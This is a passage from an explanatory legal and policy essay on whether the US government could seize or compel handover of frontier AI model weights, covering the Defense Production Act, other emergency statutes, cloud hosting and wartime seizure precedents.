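# Could a Government Seize the Weights of a Frontier AI Model, and What Would Stop It?

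## What are model weights, who holds copies, and what would count as seizing them?

Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A handful of companies, most of them American, train the most capable models, called frontier models. The leading companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to the running model. Governments buy that access for military and scientific work and argue with the companies about its terms. In June 2026, the US government ordered one company to cut off other people's access. A government this interested in a model may eventually want the weights themselves, and the company may not want to hand them over. Whether the government could get them anyway depends on the law, computer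 security and who already holds copies.

### Weights, training and inference

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. It does this through a great many multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who worked on a study of weight security by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explained in SecurityWeek that a model can have trillions of weights, which together hold everything it has learned.

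To train a model, the developer (the company that does the training and owns the weights) gives the weights more or less arbitrary starting values, runs the model on examples, and has a program adjust the values repeatedly until the outputs improve. For a language model, the examples come to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, according to the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. Most of the money goes into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and the NTIA cited an estimate that the cost of training a leading model doubles about every ten months, so the figures for current models should be far higher.

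Running the finished model is called inference. It leaves the weights unchanged, and each use costs very little. RAND put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The French developer Mistral now charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Mistral Large 4 (Mistral, 2026), or about a fifth of a cent per thousand. The gap between the cost of training and the cost of inference explains why the file is worth having. Reproducing a frontier model from scratch takes data, chips, methods and money, but according to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an outsider might be able to infer it from the file's layout.

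Most customers don't have access to the weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs to a distant computer and get outputs back. Every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner runs, so the developer can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on other machines without these controls. Developers also build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the weights can remove these safeguards with a short further round of training, called fine-tuning. The NTIA notes that changes of this kind usually take much less skill, money and computing power than training a new model.

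### How big is the file?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their frontier models, but Mistral does. It gives Mistral Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, which here means weights. The file takes about 1.05 terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, or about 2.1 terabytes at two bytes, which allows greater precision. An ordinary portable drive can hold either version. vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a guide to running a much smaller model from Meta, gives about 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, which matches this calculation.

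Mistral Large 4 is an open-weight model that anyone may download, so no government would need to seize it. Its file serves here only as a reference for size. Closed frontier models may well be larger, but probably not by enough to matter here, since RAND was already describing sizes in terabytes in 2024. Storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) shrinks the file further but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

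A model's weights are easier to store than to run. A single drive can hold a complete copy of Mistral Large 4, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips. The model uses only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters for any one token, but the server generally has to keep all of them in fast memory. The size of the weights also helps defenders a little, because RAND argued that terabytes are easier to monitor and block as they leave a network than a small file would be.

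### Where copies sit

The obvious place to find a copy of the weights is the developer's own storage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with research know-how, which is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A company can gather its weights on a few secured servers, which it cannot do with know-how. But a commercial model has to be available to customers at all hours, and RAND pointed out that this limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

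Many of those machines belong to cloud providers, and for some services the provider also receives the model itself. AWS's *Data protection* describes this arrangement for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud company sells access to models from several developers. After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software in special accounts, one for each developer in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. AWS refers here to software, not weights, but a model cannot run without its weights, so those accounts must have access to them too.

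When a developer offers a model through a service like Amazon's Bedrock, the weights sit on Amazon's servers, in accounts the developer cannot enter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that when Anthropic serves a model over an API, the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. That is right in the sense that customers receive only outputs, but it does not hold for services like Bedrock. A government that wants the weights may therefore have two companies to approach, and the one that did not train the model may care less about protecting it.

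Some copies run on government networks. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in January 2025 to put an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Venado moved to a classified network that year, and in August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on it. The Pentagon has also used Anthropic's Claude on its classified networks. While contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was deployed on those networks, according to Newsday (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company said it had no view into the deployed model and no "kill switch" for it.

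Anthropic had a reason to stress that it was powerless, since the government was accusing it of meddling in military operations. Its claim is still plausible, because a classified network is designed to keep outsiders out. But the claim doesn't establish whether Pentagon staff could read the weights as a file and move them elsewhere. A contractor may run the machines, and permission to use a model is different from permission to copy it.

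### Why taking a file differs from taking a factory

Seizing a model's weights would be very little like seizing a steelworks. When a government takes over a steelworks, the owner knows about it the same day and can no longer decide what the works produce. When the government leaves, the owner gets the buildings and furnaces back, perhaps with a claim for lost profits.

If a government copies the weights, the developer keeps the original and can go on serving its customers without interruption. But it loses the exclusive power to decide who runs the model and for what purpose. That loss is harder to show to a judge or a journalist than soldiers occupying the developer's premises.

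The developer may also not notice that its weights have been copied. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so only records of access or network traffic would reveal it, and the developer may not control those records. On Bedrock, according to AWS, developers cannot see the service's logs. This keeps customers' prompts private from developers, but it also means a developer would depend largely on AWS to learn that somebody had copied a model from Bedrock.

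The developer also cannot get the copy back. The NTIA notes that once people have downloaded weights that a developer chose to publish, the developer can neither withdraw them nor moderate their use. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak became public in January 2024. These precedents apply only partly to a government's copy. The leaked copies passed among strangers on the internet, while a state would have good reason to keep its copy on its own network, and a court could order it to delete the file. But the developer could not tell whether the government had erased its copy or hidden it, so a remedy after the copying is worth much less than one before it.

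Seizing the weights gives a government only one model, as it was on the day it was copied. The company's ability to build the next one stays with its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal only some of the methods used to produce them. They also report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace roughly holds, competitors will match a seized model cheaply within a few years. A government that wants to stay at the frontier would have to keep seizing newer weights or secure the cooperation of the people who make them.

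### Five things a government might want

News reports tend to conflate several demands that leave the developer in very different positions. Here, *seizure* means that a government obtains a copy of the weights, or control over them, without the developer's free consent. A workable test of control is whether the government could then run the model over the developer's objection.

| What the government wants | What it gains | Does it count as seizure? |
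|---|---|---|
| Priority use | Its work goes ahead of other customers' | No |
| Use without the developer's restrictions | Answers and uses that the developer's terms or filters rule out | No, while the developer can still cut it off |
| A modified model | A version trained to the government's wishes | Only if the government also gets the weights |
| A copy of the file | The ability to run and alter the model on its own machines | Yes |
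| The power to deny the model to others | Rivals or the public lose access | No |

Priority use is the mildest of these. The Defense Production Act (DPA), an American statute of 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under it, the government can place a rated order, which a company must accept and perform ahead of its other work. A rated order for access to a model would give the government priority over other customers without moving the weights.

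Restrictions have caused more friction. During its dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use, Anthropic wrote that it would much prefer to keep serving the military with two safeguards in place, and that it would help with a smooth move to another provider if the Department dropped it. If the government pressures a developer into lifting its limits but still reaches the model through the developer's API, the developer keeps the weights and, at least physically, the ability to cut off access. Such coercion may be a grave matter, but it gives the government less control than seizing the weights would.

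Seizure is harder to identify when a copy of the weights already runs on a government network. Suppose the developer agreed to that copy on conditions, the government breaks them, and the developer withdraws its consent but cannot shut the model off. By the test above, the government seizes the weights if it keeps running the model over the developer's objection, even without raiding a data centre, ordering a handover or moving a file. A government also seizes the weights if it takes control of the developer's servers, or of the keys that decrypt the weights, and leaves the file in the building.

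Whether a demand for a modified model counts as seizing weights depends on who does the work and who keeps the result. If a developer trains a special version under orders and hosts it itself, it loses some freedom but still holds the weights. If it must deliver that version for the government to run, the government has a copy, and it matters little that the public uses a different version. A government that already had the original weights would have little need to make this demand, since it could do the fine-tuning itself.

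Denial cuts off others' access to a model but does not enable the government to run it. In the clearest example, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, as Rozenshtein recounts. He thought the likely legal basis, export control law, was at least plausible on its face. The order had a drastic effect on the company, but it gave the government no copy or use of either model.

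### Two routes to the file

A government can obtain the weights without the developer's consent in two ways. In a compelled handover, a legal order requires the developer or its cloud provider to supply the file or give up control of it. The main obstacles are the limits of the statute, a judge, and a company willing to refuse and accept the penalty. Encryption offers little protection if the order goes to the person with the keys. In covert copying, someone obtains the file without the developer's knowledge. This could be an intelligence service working from outside or an insider with access at the developer, the cloud provider or a government site. Courts can do little about copying that nobody has noticed, so protection depends mainly on technical security and on records that show who has read the file. A compelled handover can also be hidden from the developer. If a government serves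 the cloud provider with an order and a gag order, which is a legal ban on telling anyone about it, the provider must obey, and the developer may learn of it years later or never.

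## Can the Defense Production Act force a company to hand over its weights?

In February 2026, American officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic serve the military on the Pentagon's terms. The Act is weaker than its reputation suggests when the government demands the weights themselves. A developer that sells only access to its model has a fairly strong argument that it does not supply weights and so may refuse an order for them. But the Act also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities, which a government determined to get the weights would probably use. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warn nobody has tried these Cold War powers on frontier models.

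### Three working titles and a missing one

Congress passed the DPA to secure supplies for the Korean War. Four of its original seven titles have lapsed, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum on the government's existing powers over AI. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I contains the powers to compel. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. § 4511), the president may require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence, and to perform them before its other work. This priorities power is the basis for rated orders. Under the allocation power, he may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in the manner and on the conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The priorities power excludes employment contracts, so the president can use it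 to order a developer to do a job but apparently not to draft the developer's engineers. The definition of national defence is broad enough to be no great obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it covers military production, homeland security, space, critical infrastructure and anything directly related.

Title III provides money, and headlines saying that a president "invokes the DPA" often refer to it. *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump used it for oil in October 2026, and *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (Akin, 2026) explains that the decision authorised purchases, commitments and financial support. Grabow complains in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties now use the Act to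 subsidise favoured industries. Title III can also make the government a part-owner. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting the Department in line to become its largest shareholder, according to the Congressional Research Service. A similar stake in an AI developer might give officials a say over its weights, but the company would first have to agree to the investment.

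Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry and the gathering of information. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes the administration using such agreements for munitions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly to section 705 of this title, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Biden's order required developers of certain powerful models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. It did not require developers to hand over the weights, and Trump repealed it at the start of his second term.

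It seems a stretch to read section 705 as covering weights, though a government lawyer could argue that a file of numbers is itself information. The president may demand information only to enforce or administer the Act, although he has wide discretion in judging what he needs. The Commerce Department has mostly used the section to survey defence industries, and running a company's model is hard to describe as finding out about the industry. The government must also keep most of what it collects confidential, a rule that suits a report on a factory's output better than a working model.

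The most relevant part of the Defense Production Act is the original Title II, which let the president requisition property for the national defence until Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953. A requisition power would fit a demand for the weights much better than anything left in the Act, since the government could take them and settle the compensation afterwards. The company would argue that Congress put the power to take property in a separate title and then let it lapse, so "allocate" in Title I cannot include that power. The government could reply that statutes often contain overlapping powers, and that an order for a copy looks more like a purchase than a requisition because the owner keeps the original. The company's argument is stronger, but it rests on an inference from what Congress dropped, and nothing in Title I expressly forbids an order for the weights.

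### How a rated order works

*Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the federal purchasing rules, defines a rated order as a contract, subcontract or purchase order that supports an approved programme and is issued under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), the Commerce Department's regulations for Title I. The order carries one of two ratings: DO, which puts it ahead of all unrated work, or DX, which puts it ahead of DO orders too. It must also state that the buyer certifies it for national defence use and that the recipient has to follow the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) adds that an urgent order for emergency preparedness must set a time limit for accepting or rejecting it.

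In general, the company must accept a rated order and fill it regardless of its other commitments. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces a further rule that the company may not charge more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated order. This stops a supplier from exploiting a captive buyer. It may also help the supplier, because the rule entitles the government to the same treatment as other customers and does not mention anything better.

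15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c) lists the grounds on which a company may refuse a rated order. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) discusses two of them. A company may refuse a buyer who will not or cannot meet its regular terms of sale or payment, and it may refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A company may also refuse an order for an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. This exception fits the weights of a model sold only through an API fairly well. But a company that has sold some of the item in that period must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.

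These grounds apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The administration could withdraw them in a particular case, and the company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not cover the demand.

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, with maximum penalties of a $10,000 fine and one year in prison. A pending bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would raise the maximum fine to $100,000. Either fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but executives are likely to care more about the prison term. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the DPA applies to AI, therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says courts can sometimes grant within days.

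This approach suits an order to provide a service, because a company that wins in court can stop providing the service. It works poorly for an order to hand over the weights, because a developer that has delivered them has already lost most of what it is suing to protect. The developer would have to get a restraining order before the delivery date, or miss the date and risk prosecution.

### Priority access to the API

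On the government's reading, a demand for priority access is an ordinary use of the Act, because the government wants a product the company already sells, on the usual terms, but ahead of other customers. Rozenshtein calls this power well established and notes that agencies regularly use it for defence purchases, including software and IT services.

The company has few grounds to object. It could dispute whether the order supports an approved programme, or show that it cannot meet the delivery date, but neither objection challenges the president's power to set priorities. The passages Rozenshtein quotes from Bullock and from James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has written on the DPA, don't cast doubt on that power either.

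The same power could help a government that had seized a copy of the weights but lacked enough machines to run the model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* reports suggestions that the government could use rated orders to get priority on cloud computing in a crisis, or to get chips ahead of private buyers. Such orders fall under the least controversial part of the Act.

### Access without the contractual restrictions

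In February 2026, the government's most likely demand under the Act was for Claude without Anthropic's ban on uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The legal dispute is over whether this would be an existing product on new terms or a new product.

The government would argue that only the contract changes, since the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. It could place a rated order on that basis, but the company might refuse because the buyer would not meet its regular terms of sale. The allocation power would serve the government better, since the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate, and dropping a usage policy is arguably a condition.

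Anthropic's best reply is that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers Claude to no one without them. The rule on equal terms also helps Anthropic, because applying the restrictions to the government is not discrimination if every comparable customer accepts the same ones. This argument would be weaker if the company had waived the restrictions for anyone else.

Bullock thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk", while Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government. Baker's work suggests more caution. He found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and he suspects that executive branch lawyers slipped its sweeping wording into the statute while nobody was paying attention. In AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), Joel Dodge, a lawyer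 at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service.

Sources disagree about whether the government has used the allocation power in recent decades. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* says that nobody has used allocation since the end of the Cold War and that the Biden administration never invoked it. The disagreement may be over which actions count as allocation and which as prioritization. Either way, a court would find few precedents, and none about software that a company has declined to sell on the buyer's terms.

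### Retraining

An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain military tasks is harder to present as a sale of something that already exists. But the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a frontier model. Baker also reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read the Act broadly and think it lets them make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make.

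Baker himself is not persuaded, writing that if Congress had meant to give the president that power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The company would also argue that it can refuse an order for a service it does not perform, and Rozenshtein agrees that a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. It could also invoke the First Amendment and the major questions doctrine, which makes courts wary of finding vast powers in vague statutes. A New York case in which the FBI failed to make Apple help unlock an iPhone is a rough precedent, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute. Dodge told AP that the government had never used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Bullock's "slam dunk" remark was about the contractual restrictions, so it does not show what he thinks about retraining.

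The government therefore has a weaker case for forcing a developer to retrain its model than it has on the contractual restrictions, and this could make it more interested in the weights. If a court refused to order the retraining, the government might ask for the weights and have its own engineers fine-tune the model.

### Delivery of the weights

Rozenshtein's article goes no further than orders to retrain a model, and neither Baker nor Bullock, as he quotes them, discusses an order to hand over the weights. Their dispute over existing and new products still applies, but the weights could count as either. In one sense they are the least novel thing a government could demand, because the file already exists. As a product for sale, though, the file may be newer than a retrained model, since a closed developer has never offered it to the public.

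The allocation power covers materials, services and facilities, so the weights, or some means of obtaining them, must fall into one of these categories. "Material" is the most promising for the government because the Act defines it to include products, items of supply and technical information ancillary to their use, as well as raw materials. A government lawyer would argue that the model is a product and the weights are its contents. Agencies already place rated orders for software, so the lack of a physical object should not matter much. The company would answer that its product is access to the model and that the weights are equipment it uses to provide that access, so an order for the product would no more cover the weights than an order for steel would cover the mill.

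Running a model for a customer is plainly a service, while handing over its weights is not, at least in ordinary English. But the government could order a company to install and maintain its model on a classified network, a service that would leave a copy of the weights on government machines. OpenAI has done this at Los Alamos and Anthropic has done it for the Pentagon, so neither could easily say that it does not perform such work. Their best protection would be the terms of those earlier installations, especially any ban on copying or moving the weights.

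The Act defines a "facility" as buildings and other improvements to land, along with the services that go with their use. That includes a data centre but not a file. The government could try to allocate a data centre's capacity to its own work, but a right to use the machines does not obviously include a right to whatever other customers have stored on them. If officials assumed that it did and took control of the servers that hold the weights, they would have seized the weights without ordering a company to deliver them.

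#### Can a file be scarce?

Allocating something usually means dividing up a scarce supply. During the Korean War, the government divided aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and a tonne used for one was unavailable for the other. But a developer can make another copy of its weights for almost nothing and keep its own. A company could therefore argue that weights are not the kind of thing anyone can allocate.

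The government probably would not need to find that a model's weights are "scarce and critical" before ordering a company to deliver one copy to the Pentagon. According to FindLaw's text of § 4511(b), the president must make that finding before he uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, and an order for one copy would not do that. The Congressional Research Service describes the finding as a condition on Title I as a whole, but the statute's wording is narrower.

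The DPAS regulations are more helpful to the company. They allow allocation only when supply falls short and priority orders cannot make up the difference or would badly disrupt the economy. The government would argue that the capability it needs is scarce, perhaps because only one company has a model that can do the job and refuses to supply it. A court might well object to treating a refusal to sell as a shortage. Still, § 4511(a) does not require scarcity, and the Commerce Department can rewrite its own regulations.

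#### Does a developer that sells access supply weights?

For a rated order, whether the developer supplies its weights to anyone matters more than any of the definitions. A developer that has kept every copy on its own servers and sold only API access is in the strongest position, because it can refuse on the grounds that it does not supply the weights and also that it makes them only for its own use.

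Few leading developers fit that description. Several have put models on government networks or given them to a cloud provider that sells access on their behalf. The government would argue that these deliveries count as supply, and would cite the rule that a company that has sold an item must accept orders for up to the same amount. The developer would reply that it granted only a limited right to run the model in a particular place and did not sell the file. This reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on contracts that are mostly secret. Developers that want to keep this ground for refusing an order therefore have a reason to state in every such contract that the customer may use the model but has no right to copy it.

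Setting a price would also be difficult. A company can't charge more for a rated order than for a similar unrated one, but there may be no similar sale to compare with the sale of a closed frontier model's weights. The parties would have to agree on a price for weights that are valuable largely because nobody else has them.

#### Which order would the government use?

If the government began with a rated order for the weights, the developer would refuse it under § 700.13(c). The Commerce Department could then direct that this ground for refusal did not apply. The developer could respond with Baker's argument that the Act does not clearly let the government order products a company does not ordinarily supply. That argument is good, and the rated order would probably fail.

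An allocation order would avoid part of this dispute. eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* requires a person to accept and comply with every allocation order, except as that section specifies otherwise, so the refusal grounds written for rated orders would not carry over automatically. The developer would have to challenge the government's authority to issue the order, arguing that "allocate" does not mean "hand over", that the lapse of Title II confirms this, and that a file in unlimited supply needs no allocating. These arguments seem stronger than the government's, but the outcome is uncertain because the government could rely on very broad language and judges often defer to presidents on national defence.

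The government could also send its order to a cloud provider that holds a copy of the weights. The provider could object that it sells computing and access and does not supply other companies' weights. But it would have less reason to fight the order, because the Act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The developer probably could not recover its losses from a provider that obeyed.

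The government may get what it wants without a court ruling. Baker observes that the availability of a power is sometimes enough to produce a result "through consultation without invoking the law", and Rozenshtein makes the same point about the threat to Anthropic, which could work without being lawful as long as it was credible. If a developer handed over its weights under such a threat, a court would have no order to review, though the handover would hardly count as free consent.

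### When the Act expires

As of the end of October 2026, the DPA was due to expire on 11 December 2026. It had been due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap funding law extended it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft prepared for that law in early August, changed the date to 11 December. The Senate approved the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it in the first days of September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes it extends.

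A lapse would remove the powers discussed here. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that survive expiry, which include the rule protecting companies that comply with orders but not § 4511. But a developer would be unwise to count on a long gap. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, and the Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one of about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and one in October and November 2025. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will deal with the December deadline through a large year-end package, another short extension or a mixture of the two, any of which could include an extension of the DPA.

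The longer-term proposal is the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The House bill's main provision on AI would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect the national defence, and would neither authorise nor forbid an order for weights.

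Some of the bill's less conspicuous changes could matter more. The Congressional Research Service reads it as confining Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the text approved by the committee attaches that condition to the subsection on general distribution in the civilian market, so an order for one company's weights might escape it. The House bill would also delete "or appropriate" from § 4511(a), so the president would have to consider an order necessary, not just appropriate. However, it would let officials waive regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I. Frontier models seem likely to count as critical technologies, so officials could try to use that waiver against the grounds for refusing an order in § 700.13(c).

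## Which other American laws allow the government to take property or production in an emergency?

If the DPA lapsed, or a court refused to interpret it as covering weights, the government could turn to several other laws, most of them written with war in mind. In 1973, *Senate Report 93-549* counted 470 emergency provisions then in force and warned that they let the president seize property and control the means of production. The laws that remain are less useful for obtaining weights than that warning suggests. The most serious threat to a developer comes from two that let the government take over the premises of a company that refuses a military order. The rest mainly cover land, communications equipment, foreign-owned property and patent applications.

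### Possession after a refused order

Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the law on the draft, lets the president order certain "articles or materials" from anyone who operates a plant, mine or other facility capable of producing them, even without a war or declared emergency (50 U.S.C. § 3816, *Utilization of industry*). The president must first decide that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorised the government to buy the items exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission. A 1953 reorganisation abolished the National Security Resources Board and the requirement that the president consult it before placing an order.

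The company must give the order the priority the president sets and fill it on time. If it doesn't, the president may take immediate possession of any of its plants, mines or other facilities and have a government agency run them to produce what the government needs. The government owes fair compensation for goods and rent for a facility. Wilful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, compared with one year and $10,000 under the DPA. Section 18 also has no expiry date.

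In 1973, Congress restricted orders that require payments of more than $25 million. The government must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may block the order. This one-house veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot overturn executive action by itself. The notice and waiting requirements may still be valid, but the government could avoid both by offering a low price for the weights, since a copy costs almost nothing to make. The company would have to deliver the weights before the price was settled, and could seek fair compensation afterwards. Its lawyers would argue that any fair price for a frontier model exceeds $25 million, so the government should have notified Congress.

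The company's best argument is that weights are not "articles or materials". In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade statute meant material things and did not include digital data sent electronically. That ruling does not bind a court interpreting section 18, and the government could try to meet the definition by ordering the weights on a physical drive. But the statute is a poor fit for software, and unlike the DPA it does not cover services, so it is not clear that the government could seize a developer's premises for refusing to give the military priority access to its API.

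Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, contains a similar power that applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". Under § 4882 (formerly § 2538), *Industrial mobilization*, the president may order "necessary products or materials" of a type that a company usually produces or could produce. If the company refuses to supply them, or to accept a price that the head of the department considers reasonable, the president may take possession of a plant that makes arms, ammunition or necessary supplies for the armed forces, or could readily switch to making them. The government must again pay fair compensation or rent, and the company's managers risk up to three years in prison.

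The word "products" in § 4882 describes a model better than "articles" does, and the section has no $25 million threshold. It also doesn't define imminent war, so the president would presumably decide whether war is imminent, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess him. But the power to take possession applies to manufacturing plants. The next section of the Code lets the Secretary of Defense keep a list of private plants equipped to make arms or ammunition, which suggests the kind of plant Congress had in mind. The government could plausibly argue that a model the military already uses is a necessary supply, but it would have more trouble arguing that a data centre is a manufacturing plant.

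### Does the building bring the weights with it?

A company ordered to deliver the file of weights stays in charge of its premises, whereas taking possession of the premises puts officials in charge and may also give them control of the weights. Officials who seize a steelworks get steel only by running it, but at a data centre that is already serving a model, they might control the weights as soon as they could direct the machines, without copying the file.

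Taking possession of the facility adds less to the government's legal power than it seems to. The government can do so only if the company fails to fill an order under the statute, so if the statute doesn't cover weights, refusing to deliver them gives the government no right to the building. Paying rent also implies that the owner will get the facility back, and section 18 allows the government to operate it only to produce the articles or materials the government needs. A developer would argue that officials who took away a copy of the weights had exceeded a tenant's rights, and the officials would reply that the copy was what they had ordered.

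Possession could matter a great deal, because officials would have physical access to the servers during the legal dispute. Whether they could obtain the weights would still depend on who owned the servers and who held the encryption keys. Section 18 applies only to the facilities of the company that received the order, and a developer that rents its computing may own little more than offices. The government would then have to send an order to the cloud provider, which could answer that it doesn't produce the developer's model. The government might reply that a facility counts as capable of production if the president decides that its owner could readily convert it.

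Officials who controlled only the building could do little with encrypted weights if the keys were held elsewhere. They would also need people who knew how to run the model, and neither statute lets the government draft a company's engineers. Section 18 leaves the laws on employment standards in force at a seized facility.

### Two wartime takeovers

The government took over many American companies during the Second World War, usually because of labour disputes. In June 1941, a strike stopped production at North American Aviation's aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. President Roosevelt sent in the Army, which broke up the picket lines and reopened the plant. Its managers did not oppose the government's aim, so they kept running production under an Army officer's supervision. The government returned the plant within about a month.

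Sewell Avery, chairman of the large retailer Montgomery Ward, refused to obey the War Labor Board's order to extend a union contract. In April 1944, Roosevelt had the Commerce Department take over the company's Chicago premises, and when Avery would not leave his office, soldiers carried him out. The government returned the premises in May, but in December the Army seized Ward properties in several cities and held them until October 1945. The shareholders owned the company throughout, and Avery remained chairman for another decade.

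A dispute over weights would probably resemble the Montgomery Ward seizure more than the North American Aviation one, because the government would be fighting the people who know how the business works. Ward's shops could open under new supervision because the clerks still came to work and knew what to do. A frontier developer depends on a much smaller group of specialists, who could resign. But the government would need them less if it wanted only a copy of the weights. It could make one during a short occupation and keep it after returning the building.

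The Ward case also bears on what "production" means. The government relied partly on a wartime law that widened section 9 of the 1940 draft act, the forerunner of section 18. A trial judge held that this law did not reach a retailer, but in 1945 an appeals court read "production" broadly enough to cover Ward. The Supreme Court later set that judgment aside as moot because the Army had left. A government lawyer would still cite the appeals court's reasoning to argue that a data centre can be a place of production, but it is weak authority, from a court judging a seizure during a world war.

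### Radio stations and wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over communications. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says the president can use them in wartime or a national emergency, and stresses that he can do so without Congress. But not all of these powers have the same trigger, which matters for data centres.

Under 47 U.S.C. § 606, the president can close certain radio stations and devices, or let a government department use or control them, after proclaiming any national emergency. He can take control of wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. That control must end within six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress may end it sooner. In both cases, the president sets the compensation. An owner who thinks it is too low receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for more.

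*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers the radio power as a possible means of seizing or closing data centres. The statute covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a very wide range of frequencies, which the memorandum says could arguably include most of the computers used for AI. It doubts that courts would accept this argument. That doubt seems right, because the devices must also be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles, and aircraft do not navigate by the stray emissions of servers. Congress clarified the wording in 1951 to deal with radio equipment that might help an enemy to navigate.

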